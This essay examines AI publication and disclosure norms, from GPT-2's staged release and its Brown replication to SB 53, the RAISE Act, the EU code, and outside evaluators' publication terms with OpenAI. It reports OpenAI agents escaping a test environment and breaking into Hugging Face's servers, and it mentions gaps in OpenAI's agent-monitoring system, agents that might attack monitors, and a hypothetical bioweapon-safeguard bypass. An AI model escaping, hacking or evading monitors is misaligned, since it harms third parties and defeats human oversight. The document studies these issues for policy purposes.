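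By today's standards, GPT-2 was very weak. It repeated itself, changed subject without warning and sometimes described fires burning under water. Even on familiar subjects such as Brexit, only about half of its attempts were reasonable, whereas current models write long reports and working software. GPT-2 has also become cheap to reproduce. *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* (Willison, 2024) describes how anyone with a rented server could train the smallest version from scratch.

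### Four releases in nine months

In May 2019 OpenAI announced a staged release of GPT-2, in which it would publish successively larger versions and watch for misuse between releases. The table gives each version's size in parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. It also shows how credible people in a Cornell University survey found text from the three larger versions.

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility out of 10 |
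|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | – |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

Before each step, OpenAI considered how easily people could produce coherent text with the next version, how soon others would replicate it, and whether anyone was already misusing the current one. From May, it also shared the two largest versions privately with selected partners. OpenAI reported that by August four research organisations were studying them. Cornell studied how easily machine-written disinformation fools people, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies examined how extremists could use the model. The University of Oregon looked for biases, and the University of Texas at Austin tested whether software could still detect GPT-2's writing after the model was trained further on specialised texts.

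In November OpenAI released the full model and reported its findings. Researchers at Middlebury had trained versions that wrote propaganda for white supremacists, jihadists, Marxists and anarchists. People had discussed using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". The full model's text was only slightly more credible than text from the version already public, which made OpenAI more willing to release it.

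The lack of known misuse does not show whether the delay worked. GPT-2 may have been too unreliable to be worth misusing, and OpenAI acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat. A better test would have compared misuse with and without a delay, but that was impossible. The Cornell scores are more informative because they suggest that the biggest gain in credibility came between the 355-million and 774-million-parameter versions. If credibility was the main danger, the decision to release the 774-million version in August mattered more than the decision to release the full model in November.

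The students who replicated GPT-2 pointed out in 2023 that OpenAI had still not published the full training data or the training code. The company had released samples of the data and about 250,000 examples of text generated by each version of the model under each setting it tested, which helped researchers build detectors for generated text.

### The Brown University replication

OpenAI had expected other researchers to reproduce GPT-2. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had done so, none of which had released a full-sized version. Some companies and laboratories had also adopted staged releases. OpenAI concluded that coordination was difficult but possible.

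Soon afterwards Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, released their own 1.5-billion-parameter copy. *OpenGPT-2*, which they wrote with colleagues, says the pair had no previous experience in language modelling. They estimated that the copy took about $50,000 of computing time, which Google provided. They argued mainly that OpenAI's delay relied on GPT-2 being hard to copy, and that they had shown it was not.

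The students adapted published code from Grover, a similar model, and OpenAI's paper described roughly how to collect the data. A hostile group would have had the same help. OpenAI's partial publication may therefore have been too open to prevent copying but restrictive enough to slow other research. However, few spammers would spend $50,000 on a model with such unreliable output, so the copy does not prove that the delay had no effect on less capable attackers.

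The training data the students rebuilt, which OpenAI had withheld, turned out to be more useful than the model. Facebook used it in developing a language model called RoBERTa, and OpenAI then built its own detector of GPT-2 text on RoBERTa, so OpenAI itself benefited from other researchers having the data. By early 2023 the students' dataset was the most downloaded of about 20,000 on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI tools, with a peak of about 1.2 million downloads in February, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

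### Releasing a fake-news generator to detect fake news

Grover's developers made the strongest case that release would help defenders. Given a headline, a date and the name of a news site, Grover writes a matching article. Its developers asked people to rate the trustworthiness of propaganda on a scale of 1 to 3. Articles by human propagandists averaged 2.19, and Grover's versions averaged 2.42.

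The same model, Grover, can be trained to recognise machine-written articles. In *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) trained several detectors on 5,000 examples of Grover's writing and a large supply of real news. Grover told the two apart with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 73 per cent for the best other models. The researchers think Grover does well because it can recognise traces of its own method of choosing words. They concluded that keeping such generators private would leave defenders with few options.

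Rowan Zellers, who led the work, gave further reasons in The Gradient. He argued that Grover was not good enough to do much damage, and that attackers would still need a lot of human labour to keep its articles on message. The largest version cost only about $35,000 to create, including data collection, so a serious attacker could build a bigger one.

That last point partly undermines the case for Grover as a defence. In the experiments, accuracy fell below 81 per cent when the generator was larger than the detector. If serious attackers train bigger models, as Zellers expected, a public copy of Grover will be least reliable against them. It could still help against people who use Grover itself or a smaller model.

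Even the 95 per cent accuracy that OpenAI's detector reached in November is too low for a detector to be used alone. Suppose a website receives a million articles, of which 10,000 are machine-written, and its detector classifies 95 per cent of each kind correctly. It will catch 9,500 machine-written articles but also flag 49,500 human-written ones, so about five in six of its warnings will be wrong. With 99.9 per cent accuracy, it would catch 9,990 machine-written articles and flag only 990 human-written ones. OpenAI thought a working system would need accuracy of 99.9 to 99.99 per cent.

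Grover's developers were also more cautious than their argument for openness suggests. They published the smaller versions at once but gave the largest only to researchers who applied, more than 30 teams, before opening it to everyone several months later. Zellers found the vetting slow and was uncomfortable that his team had invented the rules alone. He suggested that researchers upload a small version of a risky model to an online archive, where reviewers could vote on whether to release the rest.

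### The argument from computer security

Richard Socher, then chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, changed his reasons for openness during 2019. Shevlane and Dafoe recount that he first criticised OpenAI's delay by arguing that such models were not dangerous. In September Salesforce released CTRL, a model slightly larger than GPT-2 that lets users choose the style and subject of its text. Socher now accepted that language models posed dangers, but argued that these dangers made openness more important.

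Salesforce's *Introducing a Conditional Transformer Language Model for Controllable Generation* compares language model research with information security, where researchers need access to attack tools to defend against them. Gokaslan made the same comparison to criticize OpenAI. He told Shevlane and Dafoe that software researchers often delay publication for only about a month. Google's Project Zero allowed 90 days before disclosing a vulnerability at the time, but OpenAI took almost nine months to release the full GPT-2 model.

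Shevlane and Dafoe thought both sides had borrowed too much from computer security. A software company can usually fix faulty code and distribute the fix, but misuse of AI often exploits ordinary social habits. In one case, criminals imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone, exploiting the way employees recognise colleagues by their voices. No company can correct that habit with an update, and removing it would mean losing something useful.

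Warning the public about fake text has a similar drawback. People may become more suspicious of false articles but also stop believing true ones. Detection also has limits, because an attacker can test text against a public detector and use only what gets through. When Grover's developers filtered its articles this way, the remaining ones were harder to detect until the detector had trained on many of them. Detecting cloned voices might also require someone to monitor private calls.

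Shevlane and Dafoe argue that defenders may gain less from an AI paper than attackers do. The defender is often a large technology company such as Facebook, which employs many AI researchers and could probably have made the discovery itself, while a small group of fraudsters probably could not. They tentatively conclude that publication will harm security more than it helps in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security.

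The warning against copying another field's publication norms is convincing, but it does not show that OpenAI was right about GPT-2. If people's trust in written text cannot be fixed the way a software flaw can, a delay of a few months gives them little chance to prepare. The delay was most useful for research on detection and misuse, and some of that research depended on other groups releasing what OpenAI had withheld.

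### Why the most optimistic team decides

The replication also raised a problem that affects any voluntary restraint. Several teams could have released a full-sized GPT-2, and one release was enough to make the model public. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this the unilateralist's curse. It can arise even if every team cares only about the common good, because each has to estimate the effects of release and some will misjudge them. If release is harmful, the team that most underestimates the harm will go ahead.

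Suppose that each of *N* teams independently has a probability *p* of releasing a harmful result. The chance that all of them hold back is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *N* times, so:

*Chance that at least one releases = 1 − (1 − p)^N*

If ten teams decide independently and each has a 10 per cent chance of publishing a risky result, the chance that at least one publishes it is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 per cent. The result will probably come out even though each team is very likely to withhold it.

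| Number of teams | 10% chance for each | 2% chance for each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2% |
| 5 | 41% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 18% |
| 20 | 88% | 33% |

The formula assumes that the teams judge independently, but AI researchers read each other's papers and announcements, so their mistakes are likely to be related. If all ten teams always reached the same judgement, the chance of release would fall back to 10 per cent. Discussion can therefore help, although the teams may have to share the dangerous information to discuss it properly.

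Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position be less willing to act alone. They could follow an existing rule, hold a vote, or ask themselves whether most of the others would approve. In 1974 many American biologists paused experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until they agreed on safety guidelines the following year. Shevlane and Dafoe's advice to make the decision one would want the whole field to make has a similar purpose.

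Gokaslan and Cohen cited the existence of other teams as a reason to publish their replication of GPT-2. They wrote that it was not unique, so releasing it was a reasonable first step towards countering misuse. If all the other teams had reasoned the same way, the two students would have achieved nothing by holding back. But Gokaslan and Cohen may have been right that the model was not very dangerous, in which case the unilateralist's curse did not apply. The curse explains why harmful releases happen too often, but a group still has to work out which releases are harmful.

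Bostrom and colleagues raise a serious objection to their own proposed restraint. Much of what people now regard as progress came from dissidents whom most of their contemporaries would have stopped. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access presumably disapproved. A forum essay, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, cites this history as evidence against the proposed restraint. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successful rebels may be easier to remember than harmful ones, and that scientists today face less pressure to conform than before the Enlightenment.

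The unilateralist's curse also works in reverse when any one party can block publication. If a sponsor, an official and a journal can each veto a paper, the most pessimistic of them decides, and a harmless paper may never appear. A university that refuses to give sponsors a veto reduces this risk. But it leaves the decision to its researchers, so when several teams have the same dangerous result, one of them is more likely to publish it.

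### From individual decisions to shared recommendations

OpenAI, Salesforce and Grover's developers had each chosen their own release rules. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral "staged release board" decide who could test a model before its general release. Outside testers could then report unflattering results without worrying that the developer would end their access. This would have addressed a weakness in OpenAI's scheme, in which the company chose its own partners.

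The Partnership on AI, an association of companies, universities and campaign groups, took on the broader question. It had discussed publication norms with OpenAI soon after the GPT-2 announcement, and Salesforce consulted its experts before releasing CTRL. On 6 May 2021 it published six recommendations in Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), divided among three groups:

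- **Researchers** should disclose more about their work and its possible effects.
- **Research leaders** should review possible harms earlier in a project and commend staff who identify them.
- **Conferences and journals** should consider harms during peer review and set up a separate process for risky papers.

The Partnership on AI cited biosecurity and cybersecurity as fields experienced in handling hazardous information. Its recommendations apply before publication, as American policies on pathogen research eventually did. They are voluntary, so the team most optimistic about its work can ignore them. Praising researchers who find a danger in their own work may be useful, because scientists who expect trouble for reporting a hazard have a reason not to look for one.

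### What conferences ask of authors

Conferences have more power over authors than the Partnership on AI does, because they can reject papers. In 2020, NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, began requiring authors to discuss the possible benefits and harms of their work in a broader impact statement. The next year it replaced the statement with a checklist. In later versions, NeurIPS encourages authors to release code and data but allows them to answer "no", and asks what safeguards accompany a model or dataset with a high risk of misuse.

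An impact statement can easily become a formality. In 2024, ICML, another large AI conference, gave authors a standard sentence to use if they saw no consequences that needed special discussion. The sentence saves time for a mathematician with a harmless theorem, but an author who has overlooked a danger can also use it.

USENIX Security, a leading computer security conference, puts more pressure on authors to be open. Since 2025 it has required them to share research materials, such as code and data, or justify not doing so. This resembles CERN's duty to publish, but allows exemptions.

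Suppose a doctoral student has written a program that collects public information about a company's employees and sends each of them a convincing phishing message. USENIX Security would expect the student to share the program and the test data unless they could justify withholding them. They could justify withholding the working program because criminals could use it immediately, and the employees' data because publishing it would expose them. Those reasons would not apply to the statistical code, the instructions given to the people who judged the messages, or a detector for such messages, so the student would have to share these or justify withholding them separately.

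At NeurIPS the student could decline to release the program and explain why. If they released it, they would have to describe the safeguards, such as giving it only to vetted researchers. Both conferences might therefore publish the same paper, but USENIX Security would require the student to justify withholding the program, while the NeurIPS question on safeguards applies to a risky release.

The exemption at USENIX Security is also better than a simple right to publish at distinguishing researchers who withhold work because it is dangerous from those who want to keep control of it. Reviewers can ask whether the student is withholding the program because it could be used for phishing or because an employer wants to sell it. They still have to rely largely on the student's answer, since they may not be able to test a program they have not received.

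These rules apply only to people submitting papers to conferences. OpenAI announced GPT-2 on its own website with a technical report, so an impact statement or a sharing requirement would not have affected the release. Anthropic likewise made its own decision when it restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in 2026.

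## Duties to publish AI safety findings

Many AI safety findings stay in company files or outside evaluators' reports and never become conference papers. A result showing that a safeguard fails may expose a company's negligence, but attackers may also learn from it what to try. Researchers have argued for both secrecy and openness.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a Californian non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. In MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018), its director, Nate Soares, announced that new results would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning kept inside the institute unless staff decided to release them. MIRI wanted to understand how very capable AI systems would reason, and Soares feared that this understanding could also help people build such systems before anyone could control them. He also thought that researchers would avoid some ideas altogether if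 they had to weigh the danger of each one before sharing it, and that privacy by default would let them think first and decide about release later.

Unlike publication, keeping a result private was a decision MIRI could reverse. In December 2020 MIRI reported that its leaders had lost hope in most of this research, and by January 2024 it had put policy work and public communication ahead of technical research. The drawback of the policy is that outsiders can't tell whether the ideas were poor or whether criticism would have improved them, because most of the results stayed private.

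Advocates of openness argue that safeguards improve when more people can examine them. In 2024 Columbia University and Mozilla brought together 45 researchers, engineers and policy specialists to discuss how AI could be both open and safe. In the agenda they produced, they argued that openness about models, tools and governance could make AI safer through scrutiny, decentralisation and cultural diversity (Weedon, 2025, *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'*).

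In August 2025 OpenAI released two models that anyone could download and offered $500,000 in prizes for finding new flaws in them. Many more people could then test the models, but Weedon, who took part, points out that OpenAI could no longer enforce safeguards on the copies or withdraw them if somebody found a serious flaw.

Neither policy became general practice. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed a compromise in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025). It accepted that transparency sometimes conflicts with security, so companies need not share everything about their models. But it said they should disclose dangerous abilities and publish how they make decisions about risk. It also called for much stronger protection for whistleblowers, so that the public can trust companies to follow their policies. Laws in California and New York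 and an EU code of practice now require something similar.

### What companies must publish by law

California's *SB 53* has been in force since January 2026. It covers developers of "frontier models", general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. When they release a new or substantially modified model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and say whether outside evaluators took part, as the law firm ZwillGen explains.

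Companies may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. According to the legislative tracker PolicyRisk, they must explain the redactions and keep the unredacted text for five years. Regulators don't automatically receive that text under the law, but large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services separate summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months.

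The office also receives reports of "critical safety incidents", usually within 15 days. It may share these reports with the governor, legislators and other authorities, but they are exempt from California's public records law, according to *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. From 2027 the office must produce an annual report with anonymised information about incidents.

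The definition of an incident is narrow. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) lists loss of control that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of the website Hugging Face. The hack caused no known injury, so it would probably count only if the agents had deceived OpenAI in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk.

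New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026. It is closer to California's SB 53 than the earlier version was, but it kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, much shorter than California's, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Like SB 53, it allows redactions for security and trade secrets. The state office that runs the scheme will receive incident reports and summaries of internal risks. The public will not be able to request the incident reports under the state's records law, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026).

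In November 2026, New York opened its registration portal for large AI developers, and its attorney general created a unit to enforce the RAISE Act. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. According to The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the Act exempts qualifying academic research by accredited New York colleges and universities.

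The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, completed in July 2025, gives regulators more information than the public. Signing is voluntary, but it is a way for companies to show that they comply with binding duties in the EU's AI Act. Under the code's safety chapter, which applies to the most capable models, signatories send the European Commission's AI Office their full safety framework and a report on each model. They publish summaries of these documents only where this is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks, and they may leave out anything that would weaken a safeguard or reveal sensitive commercial information.

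| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public documents | Framework and risk summaries | Framework and risk summaries | Summaries, where necessary |
| Permitted removals | Security, public safety and trade secrets | Much the same | Details that weaken safeguards; commercial secrets |
| What officials receive | Incident reports and internal-risk summaries | Incident reports and internal-risk summaries | Full frameworks and model reports, and incident reports |
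| Usual time to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Position in December 2026 | In force | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | In use; the Act allowed fines from August 2026 |

All three sets of rules place the duty on the company. None gives a researcher who discovers a weakness the right to publish it, so an outside evaluator's freedom to publish depends mostly on the contract that gives it access.

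### What METR could publish

Evaluators need access to unreleased models, internal records and staff, and companies can attach conditions to that access. According to METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, it takes no payment for its evaluations, but companies give it access to models and let it use them for free. METR's terms changed several times during 2026.

| Evaluation | What evaluators could publish | The company's power over the text |
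|---|---|---|
| METR's industry report, February–March | A report on several companies | No approval of the report, but a company could redact its own information or withdraw |
| METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, June | A summary | OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve it |
| METR's Hugging Face investigation, August | A detailed report | OpenAI could redact it, and METR told readers whether the redactions mattered |
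| METR's review of OpenAI's monitoring, October | A broad summary | OpenAI could redact it, and METR could not disclose the redactions |
| Apollo Research's assessment, agreed in November | Two reports | OpenAI may request redactions, and Apollo may explain their effect |

The June terms were among the most restrictive. METR (2026) states at the top of its summary that it worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI had to approve the text. Readers can allow for this, but they can't see what the summary would have contained without those terms.

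METR had more freedom in its earlier industry report, which companies could not veto as a whole. However, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) acknowledges that companies could leave the project silently before approving the use of their private information. Suppose ten companies take part, four have serious failings, and three of those four withdraw. The report would then cover seven companies, only one with serious failings. Readers would see a rate of 14 per cent instead of 40, even if every sentence in the report was true.

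After the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, work at its offices for six days. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) wrote in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that, except where they said so, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. A commenter on the version posted to the forum LessWrong praised their work but accused OpenAI of taking credit for an independent investigation while imposing very restrictive terms.

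Readers of the review METR published on 22 October cannot know what OpenAI redacted, if anything. From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood examined the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents and found gaps in it. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the evaluators had agreed to publish only a broad summary and to let OpenAI redact sensitive information. They could not independently disclose those redactions.

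OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this. According to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*, they said the pilot was not meant to make the monitoring system fully transparent to the public and that they expected to disclose more in future evaluations.

There are good reasons to keep parts of such a report private. The AI agents that the system is supposed to watch might attack it, and an agent with internet access could read a published guide to the system's weaknesses. Companies also worry that evaluators could take trade secrets to competitors. METR's list of updates discloses that attackers stole a key to public models and later probed METR's systems, though METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) explains that METR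 sorts information into six levels of confidentiality to limit leaks, and that at the strictest level only the researchers directly involved know which unreleased model they are testing.

These reasons justify hiding technical details, but not barring evaluators from saying that a company removed something. Attackers learn very little from a marked redaction, and readers can use it to judge how much confidence to place in the rest.

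### The promise of employee-like access

In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators access similar to what employees have. That month OpenAI and five other AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that called for independent audits. Under the accord, external auditors report to an independent committee of the company's board, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The board can order changes after a bad audit, but an auditor who reports only to the board does not inform the public.

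OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. The terms for Apollo Research, a laboratory that studies whether models secretly work against their developers, improved on METR's October terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but it may not ask for removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can also explain how the redactions affect readers' ability to assess its work, according to its announcement, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

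Other terms fell short of Altman's promise. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can speak to, and Transluce, another of the four evaluators, cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that a company with so much control over an investigation cannot call it independent. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the article's criticism rests on terms that OpenAI and the evaluators published.

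OpenAI could reply that a pilot with limited access is better than no access, and thezvi largely agrees. The evaluators may still find serious problems. But thezvi objects that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, and such checks are a central reason for having outside evaluators.

### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

Employees also need to know what they may tell an evaluator. In October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, after an investigation. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI said they had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. It also said the misconduct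 went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*.

The researchers believe OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its corporate interests. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him he was losing his job because of how he communicated with METR. He said that "talking to METR was my job" and that the company gave him no details and nothing in writing.

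Balesni said OpenAI had told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. In a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, the three researchers wrote that he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. They feared that the dismissals would discourage others from speaking openly, and asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with external safety groups. A research leader at OpenAI told staff that the company "strongly agreed" with the letter's recommendations.

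The public evidence does not show who is right. OpenAI has not said what information the researchers mishandled, and it may have legal reasons not to. A company can reasonably dismiss someone who gives trade secrets to outsiders without permission. But if Korbak's account is accurate, OpenAI asked him to talk to an evaluator and then dismissed him over those conversations without telling him which rule he had broken.

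SB 53 protects certain employees who report serious dangers to the attorney general, federal authorities or responsible people inside the company. It does not give the same protection to employees who talk to a private evaluator such as METR. Those employees therefore depend on their employer's rules, and cautious ones will say little if the rules are unclear.

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI makes employees' silence more harmful. Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it by other means. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo may tell readers about the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions. This safeguard is useful, but it covers only what employees have dared to mention.

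### A serious weakness with no fix

Evaluators can more easily decide whether to publish a flaw when the developer can fix it. In July 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses a computer on a person's behalf. By combining them with another attack, its testers could take over the agent's session about half the time. They told OpenAI, which fixed the flaws and then described the case in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

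Suppose an outside evaluator finds a way past the safeguard that stops a popular chatbot from helping people make biological weapons. The method nearly always works, no attacker is known to have used it, and the developer expects a fix to take at least a year. The evaluator could disclose that the weakness exists, how severe it is, who knows about it, and how it works.

| Rule | It exists | How severe it is | Who was told | How it works |
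|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private by default, like MIRI | Private | Private | Private | Private |
| SB 53 or the RAISE Act | Perhaps in the next risk summary | Perhaps in the next risk summary | Whether evaluators took part | Company may redact |
| EU code | AI Office; perhaps the public | AI Office; perhaps the public in outline | No general public list | AI Office if relevant to the risk report; removable from the public summary |
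| METR's October terms | Broad summary, subject to redaction | Broad summary, subject to redaction | OpenAI gets the full report | Full report only |
| Apollo's November terms | Public, unless confidential | Public, with the effect of redactions explained | Public, unless confidential | OpenAI may request redaction |
| Unconditional duty to publish | Public | Public | Public | Public |

The American laws might not require the developer to disclose anything for months. Nobody has suffered harm, so the weakness is probably not a critical safety incident, and the developer must publish a new risk summary only when it releases a new or substantially modified model. But SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The developer could therefore stay silent about the safeguard, but would take a legal risk by calling it reliable.

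An unconditional duty to publish would immediately reveal both the failure and a method that any reader could use. MIRI's policy would keep the method secret but could leave hospitals, governments and other AI developers unaware of the danger. Treating the four items separately is better.

The evaluator should immediately give the full method to the developer and a competent government body. Other developers need to know enough to test whether their models have the same weakness, and the evaluator could share the technical details with them under managed access. The public should soon learn that the safeguard has a serious weakness and roughly how serious it is. The evaluator could also publish a dated list of the organisations it has told, so that none could later claim ignorance.

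The method should stay private while it remains dangerous. A fixed deadline, which works well for most software flaws, could force the evaluator to publish the method long before a repair exists. However, the developer can reduce the danger without a repair by restricting the chatbot to vetted users, removing some of its abilities or taking it offline. The evaluator could therefore set a deadline for the developer to announce which of these it will do, rather than for publishing the method. This would not work for a model that people have already downloaded, because the developer can't change or withdraw their copies.

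### Weighing secrecy against disclosure

Secrecy can hide a pattern of failures as well as a single flaw. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the hack, which he called one of 80 known incidents. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he alleges that OpenAI's lack of transparency conceals the true extent of its legal violations. OpenAI replies that it has published detailed technical and independent reports, and that every major AI laboratory has similar problems.

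No court has yet tested Bonta's claims, but the case illustrates how secrecy does harm even when no attacker benefits from a disclosure. Customers may rely on a product they would have avoided, and legislators may accept a company's assurances because they have seen only its successes. Publishing the facts later does not undo the decisions people made without them.

Disclosure can do equally permanent harm. In the chatbot example, a single reader with access to a laboratory might cause a disaster, and publication of the method could not be undone. The evaluator should therefore need much stronger reasons to publish the method than to announce the weakness. As with software flaws, attackers learn little from a general announcement unless it names the faulty component.

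A company may justify redacting an embarrassing finding by calling it dangerous. Apollo's terms forbid redacting a finding simply because it is unfavourable, but someone still has to decide whether a sentence is dangerous or merely embarrassing. If OpenAI makes that decision alone, the clause gives little protection. An evaluator that can mark each redaction and publicly dispute it has more influence, even if it can't publish the missing text.

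A duty to publish can specify in advance that a company must disclose its safety plans, the general results of its tests and the fact that it has removed something, with a deadline and a penalty for lying. Someone outside the company must still read the full text to judge how much technical detail is safe to release, how long a method will stay dangerous and whether a particular redaction is honest, because no rule can settle these questions in advance. The EU's AI Office can do this for the reports it receives, but in California the unredacted framework normally stays in the company's own files.
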